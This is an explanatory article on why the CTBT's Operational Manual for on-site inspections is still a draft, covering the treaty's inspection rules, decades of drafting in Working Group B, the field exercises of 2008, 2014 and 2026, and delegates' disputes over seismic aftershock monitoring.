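# The unfinished manual for nuclear test ban inspections and its lessons for AI testing annexes

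## The test ban treaty, its on-site inspections and the manual they need

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. If one member suspects another of breaking it, the members can send an international team to search the suspected place, which is called an on-site inspection. The treaty outlines how inspections work and leaves the detailed procedures to an Operational Manual. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than three years, but the manual, which states began drafting in the late 1990s, is still a draft in 2026. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026) were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia without an agreed manual.

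### The ban, and why it is not in force

The treaty's full text is in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). CTBTO is the treaty's organisation in Vienna. For now it exists only as a Preparatory Commission, made up of all the states that have signed, with an international staff called the Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat). Article I forbids the parties to set off nuclear explosions of any size and for any purpose, including civilian ones. They must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their control, and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's.

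Diplomats negotiated the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September. States had therefore already bypassed a consensus rule once to adopt this treaty.

Entry into force is harder, because Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 states listed in Annex 2. Those states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any one of them can block the treaty indefinitely. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) reports that by August 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, including 35 of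 the 44. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not on the Annex 2 list, so nine required ratifications are still missing. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at*, counts the United States, Russia and China among the states that refuse to ratify. Bill Clinton signed the treaty for the United States on 24 September 1996, and exactly thirty years later Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* described it as still not in effect.

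Until the treaty enters into force, no state can request an inspection. The verification system has four parts: the International Monitoring System; a procedure for asking another state to explain a suspicious event; on-site inspections; and measures, worded as voluntary, to keep states from mistaking large chemical explosions for nuclear ones. The monitoring system, a worldwide network planned at 321 stations and 16 laboratories, already runs provisionally. The Secretariat collects and analyses the data, but the states judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

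### An inspection from request to report

Any party may request an inspection on the territory of a party or in a place that no state controls, such as the high seas. It must base the request on data from the monitoring system, technical information from its own sources, such as satellites and seismic networks (called "national technical means" in the treaty), or both. The request must give the estimated place and time of the event with margins of error, a map of the area to be searched, and all the data that led to the suspicion.

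The request goes at the same time to the Director-General, who will head the Secretariat once the treaty is in force, and to the Executive Council. The Council will have 51 member states, elected by the full membership, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The Director-General has six hours to tell the accused state, which then has 72 hours to explain itself. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval needs at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. This threshold is between a bare majority of the Council (26) and the two-thirds of all its members (34) needed for most matters of substance.

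If the Council approves, the team must reach its point of entry into the country within six days of the request and start work within 72 hours of arriving. The search must therefore begin at the latest nine days after the request.

The inspection area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The monitoring system located North Korea's first test, in 2006, to within an ellipse of 880 square kilometres, and its sixth, in 2017, which was much larger and recorded by far more stations, to within 109, according to CTBTO. Both ellipses are smaller than the maximum inspection area, though the first is only slightly smaller. The team may have at most 40 people in the country at one time, except while drilling, and none of them may be a national of the accusing or the accused state. A full team covering the largest area would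 have one person for every 25 square kilometres, so much depends on where they look first and what equipment they use.

The Protocol, the treaty's technical companion, lists the techniques the team may use and forbids all others. For the first 25 days after approval, the inspectors may fix their position, observe the area, take photographs and infrared images, measure radioactivity, take samples of soil, water and gas, and listen for aftershocks. They must send the Council a progress report by the end of that period. Unless the Council stops them, they then move on to the continuation period, in which they may also send seismic waves into the ground to look for cavities and rubble, map magnetic and gravitational fields, use ground-penetrating radar and measure electrical conductivity. Drilling for radioactive samples requires a separate vote. The inspection may last up to 60 days from approval,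 and the Council can add up to 70 more.

| What the Council decides | Time it has | Votes, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start | 96 hours from the request | Starts only if 30 vote in favour |
| Whether to go on after the progress report | 72 hours | Goes on unless 26 vote to stop |
| Whether to drill | 72 hours | Drilling only if 26 vote in favour |
| Whether to extend beyond 60 days | 72 hours | Extension only if 26 vote in favour |
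| Whether to end early, if the team recommends it | 72 hours | Ends unless 34 vote against ending |

During the inspection, the inspected state may shield sensitive places and data under rules known as managed access. At the end, the inspectors write a factual report on what they did, what they found, how far the state cooperated and how much access it gave. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

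### The bargain of 1994–96

Those rules are a compromise, reached late in the talks, between states that wanted inspections to be easy to get and states that wanted them to be hard. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), written during the talks, describes a draft that ran to 97 pages at the end of 1995, with over 1,200 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. By then the negotiators had largely agreed on the monitoring system but had made little headway on the hard political choices about inspections. Early in 1996 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, still listed inspections among six outstanding issues.

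*Article IV*, an American clause-by-clause commentary on the verification article, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, records two of the disputes. In one, some states objected to counting national technical means as grounds for an inspection, or as a way of verifying the treaty at all. They believed the few countries with good satellites and sensors would use them selectively against the rest. At the insistence of the United States, the treaty allows a request to rest on such information alone. In return, the objectors got a phrase requiring states to gather it with respect for the sovereignty of others. According to the commentary, the phrase adds nothing to what international law already required, which may be why the United States accepted it.

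The other dispute was about delay. One group wanted compulsory consultation and technical evaluation before any vote, ending in a report by the Director-General on which the Council would base its decision. Their opponents pointed out that some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly, so a slow procedure might let the evidence disappear. The negotiators agreed that consultation would take place while the Council considered the request. The Director-General must ask the accused state for an explanation, but the state's 72 hours to answer fall within the Council's 96-hour deadline and do not extend it.

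FAS presents this dispute from the side that wanted easier inspections and only summarizes the other camp's reasons. But the voting rules reflect both camps' concerns. Starting an inspection takes 30 positive votes, which should reassure a state that fears harassment. Once the team is in the country, the inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it.

### What the Protocol settles and what it leaves to the manual

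The negotiators settled small questions as well as big ones in the treaty. Part II of the Protocol, which covers inspections, is extremely detailed in places. It limits the first flight over the inspection area to 12 hours and 1,500 metres, allows up to four inspectors on board, and lists what they may carry: field glasses, passive location-finding equipment, video cameras and hand-held still cameras. After fourteen paragraphs at this level of detail, a fifteenth provides that the procedures for overflights "shall be detailed in the Operational Manual for On-Site Inspections".

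The same wording appears near the beginning of Part II, in paragraph 13, where it covers inspection procedures as a whole. Other provisions leave narrower matters to the manual. The Secretariat must train inspectors "pursuant to the procedures specified in" the manual, and specifications for using the equipment are to be "as detailed in" it. When samples leave the country for analysis, "details of such analysis shall be elaborated in" the manual, as shall the procedures the Director-General uses to keep those samples safe and confidential.

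None of these phrases marks where detail ends and substance begins. Signatories gave a rough idea in November 1996, in the resolution that set up the Preparatory Commission. It directs the Commission to prepare a manual with "all appropriate legal, technical and administrative procedures", and an appendix lists nineteen items that the manual would probably need. Some are clerical, such as forms for nominating inspectors or rules for reimbursing the host. Others govern the inspection itself, such as how the inspected state exercises its rights or how inspectors carry out each permitted technique. None of the nineteen cites the eleven paragraphs on managed access, although these are the ones most likely to cause an argument in the field. The appendix is explicitly illustrative, and paragraph 13 is broad enough for the manual to cover access anyway, but the appendix gave delegates no guidance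 on how much the manual should say about it.

### Who drafts, who approves, and whether they may vote

Until the treaty enters into force, Working Group B, the Preparatory Commission's working group on verification, drafts the manual. The group is open to every signatory. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that it was holding its 67th session in August 2026. The Commission then recommends a text to the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all states that have ratified the treaty. The Conference is to "consider and approve" the manual at its first session.

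That first session must open within 30 days of entry into force, which comes 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifications. If the nine missing states ratified, the Commission would have about seven months to finish. The treaty also requires the verification system to be ready when it enters into force, before that session. But the Commission doesn't have to wait for the ratifications. It could agree on its recommendation now and have the text ready for the Conference.

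On paper, the Commission could send the manual forward over the objection of a few states. The 1996 resolution provides that its decisions "should be taken by consensus". If consensus fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach it. If that does not work, the Commission decides procedural questions by a simple majority and matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With all 187 signatories voting, 125 could send the manual forward. The Conference has almost the same rule. It seeks consensus as far as possible, pauses for 24 hours if that fails, and then decides by a two-thirds vote.

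The signatories therefore decide by consensus out of custom, though their rules don't require it. The resolution has no separate voting rule for working groups, but the Commission would keep its own powers even if a working group were blocked. So one state can hold up the manual for decades only if the others choose to let it.

### Why the manual carries so much weight

The Protocol is part of the treaty and equally binding, but the manual has a lower status. Under Article II, operational manuals "shall not constitute integral parts of this Treaty or the Protocol" and are meant to "guide" the verification system. Once the treaty is in force, the Secretariat may change the manuals with the Executive Council's approval, which requires 34 of 51 votes if the Council treats the change as a matter of substance. States outside the Council have no vote; the Secretariat only has to inform them of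 the changes.

Article VII provides two ways to change the Protocol. The ordinary one is an amendment conference, where an amendment passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The other is a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes. The Council recommends a change, which is adopted unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the Conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. This procedure applies only to Parts I and III of the Protocol, on the monitoring system and on chemical explosions, and to the Protocol's annexes. Article VII expressly excludes everything else, so Part II, on inspections, can be changed only through an amendment conference.

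So a single party can veto any change to the inspection rules, however technical. No one can propose an amendment before the treaty enters into force, so Part II remains as the negotiators wrote it in 1996. If a paragraph is ambiguous, impractical in the field or out of date, the manual is the only place to address the problem.

The manual cannot add new techniques, because inspectors may use only those listed in the Protocol. It can specify how inspectors use the listed techniques, in what order and with what settings, which may have much the same effect as adding a new one. Under Article IV, states are to write some improvements in verification into the operational manuals "if appropriate" and put others through the amendment procedure, but the article gives no test for deciding which route an improvement should take.

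## Drafts and field exercises, 1997 to 2026

Work on the manual began in April 1997, seven months after the treaty opened for signature. Experts from more than forty signatories met in Vienna for two weeks, chaired by Ola Dahlman of Sweden. Ten task leaders, each responsible for one or more subjects, had prepared draft reports. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) lists seventeen tasks for the group, only the last of which concerned inspections.

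Planning for inspections was also less advanced than planning for the rest of the verification system. The April session produced outlines for the manuals of the monitoring stations and the international data centre, and the group planned to have first drafts ready for the Commission's next session. For inspections it had only a tentative list of subjects and hoped to have an outline by then. The experts first wanted to discuss inspection technologies in more detail, which was sensible because it is hard to write instructions for equipment that has not been chosen. They proposed a seminar on these technologies for August.

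### From rolling text to model text

The first drafts came in 1998. The UN's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998), dated 11 August, contained 68 pages of text for chapter 6, which covers inspection techniques in later versions. The UN's 36-page *Draft concept of operations* (1998) followed three weeks later. A concept of operations describes who does what in an inspection, in what order and with what support.

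Both texts grew fast. By April 1999, the work on the concept of operations filled 105 pages in the UN's *Compilation of work on the draft concept of operations* (1999). That August, the UN's *Drafting elements of on-site inspection operational manual* (1999) covered two sections of chapter 6 in 109 pages, far more than the chapter's first draft a year earlier. Other pieces were short, such as the UN's *Contribution to the OSI Operational Manual* (2000), which dealt with the handling of an inspection request in three pages.

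These early drafts contributed to a rolling text, a draft that negotiators carry over from one session to the next. Delegations add their proposals, and wording that even one delegation won't accept stays in square brackets. A proposal usually stays in unless its sponsor withdraws it, so rolling texts tend to grow.

By 2008 the group had switched from a rolling text to a model text, which shows how the finished document might read. The task leader chooses among competing wordings, and delegations then propose changes to the result. CTBTO's *Model text for the draft OSI Operational Manual* (26 February 2008) has 252 pages, including charts, graphs and tables. The group probably switched because somebody had to cut the rolling text down to something an inspector could follow.

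The model text was easier to read than the rolling text it replaced, but at least one state did not regard the omissions as settled. In 2009 Iran presented a paper listing points from the rolling text that were missing from the model text. Its delegates said they cared about the concepts more than the exact words, and asked the task leader to restore the points somewhere, even if only in brackets or in a note. He suggested that they draft the text themselves.

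### The years without the United States

The United States withdrew from the inspection work in the early 2000s and returned in 2009. A leaked cable from the US mission in Vienna to Washington about the CTBTO session of August 2009 shows some of the harm caused by its absence.

At that session Wang Jun, who headed the documentation section of the Secretariat's inspection division, reviewed the past technical workshops. Wang saw a clear drop in the intensity and coverage of technical subjects in 2000, when, in the cable's words, "major players (i.e., the United States) left the program". The topics for coming workshops still included which techniques and equipment were essential and how inspectors should apply the most important ones, much the same topics Working Group B had wanted to discuss in 1997.

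This is one official's impression, reported by the delegation it flattered, and we cannot tell from it how many months or years the absence delayed the drafting. But the same cable contains some support for it. After more than ten years of drafting, Malcolm Coxhead, the task leader for the manual, told the Americans he would welcome their help with all of it, and singled out the text on radioactive traces, especially on how to sample noble gases. These gases can seep to the surface after an underground explosion and are among the best evidence an inspection team could find.

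The Americans' return also created more work for the group. They brought revisions to all seven papers Coxhead had circulated for the session, and the other delegations accepted most of the changes. The Americans objected to the chapter on confidentiality, a compromise reached without them. Coxhead said he understood their arguments, but that the group had already spent "a lot of time and capital" on that chapter.

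### Kazakhstan, 2008

While delegates have been drafting the manual, the Secretariat has organised three Integrated Field Exercises, in which one team plays the inspectors and another plays the inspected state. None of the teams had an agreed manual. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik, shows how far the first two exercises used each of the 17 permitted techniques and lists which techniques the Secretariat expected to have ready for the third.

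| | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 to 24 September | 3 November to 9 December | 10 October to 20 November |
| People | 185 on site | Over 250, some of them in Austria | About 250 |
| Inspection area | 1,000 km² | Nearly 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| Equipment | Almost 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | About 150 tonnes |
| Techniques, out of 17 | 4 fully used, 5 partly | 15 used at least partly | 14 fully ready, 3 partly |

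The first exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site. The Secretariat chose it largely because inspectors could search for traces of real nuclear tests there. The CTBTO flew in six truckloads of equipment. The Acronym Institute's count of people on site, shown in the table, includes about 50 helpers from the host country.

According to the Arms Control Association, in the scenario a fictional state, Fiducia, requested an inspection of another, Arcania, after a suspicious event on 22 August. Inspectors from 22 countries began arriving in Almaty on 1 September. The team had 49 members but, according to CTBTO, never more than 40 in the field at once, the treaty's limit. After three weeks of searching, the inspectors could not prove that a nuclear explosion had taken place.

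Tibor Tóth, then head of the Secretariat, told Working Group B that preparations for the exercise had lasted three years and occupied about a third of the staff for six months. He thought the exercise was one or two orders of magnitude larger than any earlier field exercise under an arms control agreement.

Before the lessons could change the draft, evaluators and workshops had to identify them. Coxhead then grouped them by theme and wrote a paper on each theme, with changes to particular paragraphs of the model text. In August 2009 Working Group B began going through these papers line by line. A workshop on the exercise had already made recommendations, but Brazil would not support endorsing them, and Iran insisted that the group consider them before anyone used them in a text, so the same points had to be discussed again.

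One practical lesson was that the inspectors needed clearer procedures for finding and marking the boundaries of the inspection area. The people playing the inspected state had not known some of their main obligations, so Coxhead drafted a list of the help such a state should be ready to give. At the end of the exercise, the two teams were still reviewing the report of preliminary findings while workers took down the base around them. Britain concluded that an electronic copy would make the review easier, but the Secretariat and China wanted signed paper because they worried about tampering.

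Delegates also drew on the exercise in arguments that would otherwise have been theoretical. Iran's experts doubted that a network of seismometers would be much use, because they thought analysing the data would take at least ten days. The Secretariat replied that it had taken four or five in Kazakhstan. When Iran proposed that inspectors leave the country within 72 hours of finishing, Britain pointed out that leaving Kazakhstan had taken six days.

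The group worked slowly even with evidence of this kind. The American cable describes discussions on six of Coxhead's themes, and in five of them the delegates left points for later. On the sixth, boundary marking, Coxhead promised a cleaned-up text before the session ended.

### The plan of 2009

Coxhead also presented a timetable, in a paper called *Planning for the Third Round of Elaboration of the Draft OSI Operational Manual*. "Elaboration" is the diplomats' word for working through a draft and improving it. The paper assigned parts of the model text to the next eight sessions of Working Group B. It gave no dates, but the group meets twice a year, so the Americans calculated that the review would take until 2013, even if no one raised any further issues.

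Japan endorsed the plan in full, provided the group could amend it later. Others wanted to speed it up but disagreed on how. Britain suggested that workshops draft text for the group to consider. Germany opposed this and preferred extra sessions, as did France. The United States wanted both extra sessions and workshops on the subjects where states had not even agreed on the concepts. It complained that the group was trying to write procedures for ideas it had not yet accepted.

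Iran rejected "any artificial deadlines". Its delegates argued that states have the right to raise issues until the Conference of the States Parties approves the manual, and that the group needed time to learn from future activities. They also named six subjects they thought the plan had left out, including managed access, confidentiality and compensation for the inspected state. Britain replied that "targets are not deadlines" and that nothing in the treaty prevents the group from finishing before the first Conference.

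Both were right about the treaty. But the Conference can't meet until the treaty is in force, so under Iran's position, taken literally, the drafting could continue until every required state has ratified.

Iran would not allow the session's report even to mention the plan. Coxhead said that the paper was his own and didn't need the group's acceptance, which let the plan stand without committing anyone to it. The group then argued about how the report should describe future work. Iran objected to any recognition that more sessions were necessary, and Britain proposed saying only that the group needed more time.

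Others besides Iran disliked fixed dates. The Secretariat had a separate Action Plan for 2009 to 2013, which covered equipment, training and exercises and ended with another large exercise in 2013. According to the Americans, Working Group B would endorse that plan, subject to funding, if its dates were also treated as targets.

The exercise took place a year late, and the manual missed its target by much more. In the autumn of 2012, with about a year of the eight sessions left, Working Group B's other inspection task leader, Vitaly Shchukin, told a workshop that some of its feedback would help in drafting the manual (Sweeney, 2013, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*). CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes states as still working on the draft twelve years after the target date. Working Group B held its 33rd session in August 2009 and its 67th in August 2026, so it has met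 34 times since Coxhead asked for eight sessions.

### Jordan, 2014

The second exercise, in Jordan, was better prepared than the first. The Secretariat practised parts of the inspection separately beforehand, whereas in Kazakhstan it had tried many of them for the first time and all at once. In April 2012 it rehearsed the launch of an inspection, mostly as a command exercise in which nobody travelled far. In September 2012 it rehearsed arrival and departure, with more than 90 people, 65 tonnes of equipment and 17 tents. It planned to rehearse the search itself in May and June 2013, which left about 18 months to correct mistakes.

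The workshop that Sweeney reported on reviewed the first two of these rehearsals. Its 83 participants, from the Secretariat and 19 states, found that logistics, administration and planning had improved considerably since 2008. They were less satisfied with health and safety and with how the team checked its equipment at the base. The workshop divided its findings into lessons from the rehearsals, proposals for the coming exercises and issues for Working Group B, the body that drafts the manual. So only some of what the inspectors learned went to Working Group B, and much of the rest was for the Secretariat to fix.

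Experts from about 50 countries took part in the exercise in Jordan (Labak, Chiappini and colleagues, 2016). Their equipment weighed three times as much as in Kazakhstan in 2008, and they could do far more with it. *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (Global Issues, 2014) reports that the inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques, after four years of preparation. They did, at least in part, three things they had not done in Kazakhstan: measure radioactive xenon, map the gravitational field and send seismic waves into the ground. They also had a full set of 50 seismic stations, up from 30, and a procedure for visual observation on the ground, which the Secretariat had not developed in time for the 2008 exercise.

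Jordan showed that a well-equipped team could search a large area in five weeks. That was a real achievement, but Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Secretariat, went too far when he concluded that "We have now mastered all components of the verification regime". The inspectors had not drilled in either Kazakhstan or Jordan, although drilling is the most intrusive technique the treaty allows and the only one that needs its own vote. They had also not tried resonance seismometry, which is used to look for underground cavities by the way the ground vibrates. The manual was still a draft, so states could still change the procedures the team had followed.

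### Namibia, 2026

Twelve years passed before the next full exercise. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced that the Preparatory Commission had approved Sri Lanka as host for 2025. The country still seemed keen on 3 January of that year, when its Ministry of Defence published *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025), which predicted hundreds of foreign visitors and more than 10 million euros in revenue. In February Sri Lanka told Working Group B that it could not host the exercise.

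Namibia had offered in 2022 to host the exercise, and the Secretariat found that its proposal was still workable. The Commission agreed to negotiations in May 2025, and Namibia confirmed in November that it would host (CTBTO, 2025). The change of host delayed the exercise by a year. A last rehearsal had already taken place in Hungary in 2024.

The inspection area was in the coastal Erongo region. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes it as stretching from the Khan River to the Rössing Mine and the Valencia project, across desert, rock and dry riverbeds. Parts of it have soil naturally rich in uranium, so inspectors measuring radioactivity had to contend with natural background radiation. The organisers used a fictional scenario and artificial data, with no nuclear material or explosions. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise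 kicks off in Erongo*, puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars and reports that teams were looking for sites planted in the area.

The inspectors worked from a temporary base in the town of Swakopmund, as Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports. Their equipment arrived by sea and air. Robert Floyd, who now heads the Secretariat, told Kommersant during the exercise that Russian experts were taking part. Some participants played the state that had requested the inspection. Floyd considers such realism very useful because planning on paper can't anticipate everything.

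Three techniques were still not fully ready when the Secretariat planned the exercise: drilling, resonance seismometry and the measurement of argon-37, a radioactive gas that a nuclear explosion produces in the surrounding rock. The Secretariat had only a concept for drilling, and it could collect resonance seismometry data but not process them. It could send argon-37 samples elsewhere for analysis, but its own system for processing and measuring them was still at the design stage at the end of 2025.

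The Secretariat's programme for 2026 and 2027 provides for a review of the exercise and a multiyear plan towards being ready to inspect when the treaty enters into force. In 2009, delegates were already debating what "ready" should mean, and Shchukin told them that the Action Plan depended on agreeing a definition.

### The Secretariat's own procedures

Inspectors can't wait for an agreed manual before they train, so the Secretariat writes more detailed instructions of its own. CTBTO's *On-site Inspection Procedures and Methodology* lists subsidiary manuals, standard operating procedures and work instructions, which cover everything from decisions at headquarters to tasks in the field. These documents are meant to explain how to carry out the rules that states set in the manual, but the exercises needed usable instructions by a fixed date. Before the rehearsals of 2012, the Secretariat's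 planners listed the procedures they would need and then wrote or updated them, while Working Group B was still discussing the draft manual.

These instructions settle important matters, such as how the team decides where to look first. The Secretariat has developed a method for this called search logic. The team divides the area into zones, asks what it needs to know about each, and plans missions to find out. As results come in, it reassesses everything it knows and changes its priorities. Mapping software guides the inspectors through each step, from the first question to the report. The manual could regulate all of this, but until it does, inspectors learn it from the Secretariat's documents and software.

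The Secretariat was also able to improve overflights without waiting for an agreed chapter on them. In 2025 it upgraded the equipment for the first flight over the inspection area so that all four inspectors on board could record location-tagged information at the same time, and it updated its field guide to match. The same year, at a cave in Slovakia, experts tried distributed acoustic sensing, a newer method of recording seismic waves, for the first time in preparing for inspections. China provided much of the technical support.

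The Secretariat revised many of its documents in 2025 based on training and exercises. States continued to work on the draft manual, but the Secretariat kept the version for the Namibia exercise unchanged. This made sense because 250 people can't prepare with a text that changes every six months. But any wording states agreed after the freeze was not used in the exercise. Testing it in a full rehearsal will have to wait for the next exercise, and the gaps between exercises so far have been six and twelve years.

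From 4 to 6 November 2025, ten experts from eight states met in Vienna to compare the Secretariat's documents with the draft manual. According to CTBTO, this was the first systematic attempt to do so. By then the Secretariat had 140 stand-in inspectors on its roster and another 96 in training, from 74 states in all. They had been learning procedures that no one had checked as a whole against the text the states were negotiating. The experts suggested ways to develop the Secretariat's documents and inspection capabilities in the long term.

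## Disputes over how much the manual should fix and how much inspectors should decide

Many of the arguments over the draft manual are about how much it should prescribe and how much it should leave to the inspectors. The best public record of them is the leaked American cable on the CTBTO session of August 2009. The cable, dated 3 September 2009 and marked "sensitive but unclassified", covers the drafting topic by topic in more than a hundred numbered paragraphs and names the countries on each side.

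The cable is still one delegation's account. The Americans had instructions from Washington and were reporting on how they had carried them out. They call one Russian intervention they disagreed with "a confused presentation", and we know Iran's arguments only through the Americans, who opposed most of them. The cable covers nine days, 17 to 25 August, and the delegates left most decisions to later sessions. So it shows what they argued about and why, but not how the arguments ended or what the draft contains today.

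### Listening for aftershocks

The longest technical argument was about seismic stations. An underground explosion cracks and strains the rock around it, which then produces small aftershocks as it settles. If inspectors can locate these aftershocks, they don't have to search the whole inspection area.

But the aftershocks are weak. Ford and Walter (2023), in *The observed inefficiency of explosions to produce large aftershocks*, studied records of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan and American tests in Nevada. On average, the largest aftershock was about 2.5 magnitude units smaller than the explosion, whereas for earthquakes the gap is about 1.2. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a gap of 2.5 units means the ground moves about 300 times less. The gap varied widely. In Nevada it was usually between 1 and 4 units, and for 68 of the 202 explosions the regional catalogue contained no matching aftershock.

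Aftershocks also become less frequent, roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the explosion, so three days of listening that start on day 20 will detect only about half as many as three days that start on day 10. Soft rock produces fewer aftershocks than hard rock, and they die out sooner.

Stations therefore have to be close to the source, but the inspectors don't know where it is, so they have to spread stations across the area. The draft manual put neighbouring stations 3 to 6 kilometres apart, and the Secretariat proposed changing this to 3 to 5. A small change in spacing has a larger effect on the number of stations, because on a square grid that number is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

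| Distance between stations | Area per station | Stations for 1,000 km² | Greatest distance from an explosion to the nearest station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 9 km² | 111 | 2.1 km |
| 5 km | 25 km² | 40 | 3.5 km |
| 6 km | 36 km² | 28 | 4.2 km |

These figures ignore the edges of the area and places where nobody could put a station. The team in Kazakhstan in 2008 had 30 stations, enough for a 6-kilometre grid but not a 5-kilometre one. To cover the whole area at 3 kilometres, it would have needed four successive rounds. At three days of listening per round, that is 12 days, plus the time to dig up, move and reinstall the instruments. The inspected state also has to give inspectors access to each station site, so a finer grid is more intrusive as well as more work.

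A wide grid, however, misses more aftershocks. An explosion midway between four stations is twice as far from the nearest one on a 6-kilometre grid as on a 3-kilometre grid. Because the waves spread out as they travel, doubling the distance roughly halves the signal, which is equivalent to a drop of 0.3 in magnitude. Aftershocks become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the station would miss about half of the aftershocks it would have detected on the finer grid. Absorption in the rock weakens the signal further.

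Japan and Iran asked why the Secretariat wanted to change the range. Japan also asked whether the new figure was consistent with another passage of the draft, which put seismometers within a few kilometres of the source, and wanted the manual to specify where inspectors should place the stations. A Secretariat official replied that field tests had shown 3 to 5 kilometres to be preferable, and that stations detected much less beyond 6 kilometres. The drop beyond 6 kilometres is a reason to stop at 6, which the old text already did. The cable records no figures for the step from 6 to 5. By the same rough calculation as above, that step would save about a sixth of the detectable aftershocks at the worst-placed point, but would require 12 more stations. It may well be worthwhile, but Japan and Iran had asked a fair question. Coxhead left the matter for further study.

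The Americans objected to the whole approach. They thought such rules restricted the inspectors too much, and that at some point states had to trust the inspectors' expertise. Britain agreed. Iran replied that the inspectors would decide, but that the manual had to give them specific guidelines for doing so. Coxhead agreed with the Americans that the team leader should have flexibility.

The Americans then asked whether inspectors would ever set up stations in any pattern other than a grid. The Secretariat expected them to use a grid. It shared the worry about too much detail but did not think the draft had reached that point. The Americans still proposed a replacement text that made the layout and spacing depend on the terrain, sources of noise and other conditions at the site. Its last sentence was "Each station should monitor as long as the Team Leader directs." Iran wanted that sentence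 clarified, and Coxhead postponed the whole text to the next session. Iran had a point here too, because a team leader could set up five stations for an afternoon without breaking such a rule. But a compulsory grid could force inspectors to put a seismometer beside a busy road.

Coxhead's own paper had each station listening for at least two to three days. Iran thought this was too long because it expected the analysis to take another ten. The Secretariat replied that analysis had taken four or five days in Kazakhstan. Under the treaty's timetable, if the Council takes its full 96 hours to approve an inspection and the team uses all the time it has for getting there, about 20 of the first 25 days are left when the search begins. Three days of listening and five of analysis would leave 12 days to act on the results, while Iran's estimate would leave seven.

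Japan and Egypt also wanted to limit listening during the continuation period. Japan would have allowed it only case by case, and Egypt not at all. Coxhead pointed out that the treaty permits it. He thought the team leader should decide whether to use it, without detailed rules in the manual.

### Iran's eight demands

Iran's delegates also listed eight things that they thought Coxhead's paper on seismic listening did not cover adequately:

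1. how to set up a network of stations
2. how to decide the number of stations
3. what the equipment can and cannot do
4. when, where and how to use the technique
5. how to choose the part of the area to cover
6. how to adapt the method to the terrain
7. which seismic signals to expect, as a guide to choosing equipment
8. how to determine the magnitude of a tremor, with a proper definition of "expected detection thresholds", a term in the draft

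Coxhead answered that the draft already dealt with many of these points and asked for the list in writing. The Iranians said their written version was not ready to hand over, but they thought the group knew enough to respond. He left the Iranians to resolve this with the Secretariat.

Meeting all eight demands would have filled a chapter of the manual with textbook seismology. But the last concerned how small a tremor the network had to detect, and without knowing that, nobody could say whether a spacing of 5 or 6 kilometres was close enough. Experts had a figure by May 2011, when a workshop in Baden, near Vienna, worked on the list of inspection equipment. According to *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011), the system should detect, locate and characterise aftershocks down to magnitude −2. (Magnitudes can be negative because the scale is logarithmic.) The experts also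 required at least 50 mini-arrays, small groups of sensors that each serve as one station, and took this number from a table in the draft manual. Spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, 50 stations would be about 4.5 kilometres apart, which satisfies both the old range and the new one.

### Boundaries and departure

Inspectors may search only inside the inspection area, so a misplaced boundary marker could send them onto land they have no right to enter or keep them off land they are entitled to search. After the difficulties in Kazakhstan, the Secretariat wanted clearer procedures. Iran and Russia asked for the manual to name the types of position-finding equipment and the procedures for using it. Britain and Coxhead resisted, again because they wanted to give inspectors as much flexibility as possible.

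Iran also proposed that the team and the inspected state should agree before anyone put down a marker. The Americans objected that either side might need to mark a boundary at once, for safety or because a technique required it, with no time to negotiate. The delegates settled on new wording that called for consultation, which was one of the few real compromises in the cable and a sensible one. Inspectors must listen to the state but can then go ahead without its consent, so the state cannot hold up the work by withholding it. The Protocol (CTBTO, 2023) has much the same rule for the inspection plan, under which inspectors have to take the state's suggestions into account but decide how the inspection will proceed.

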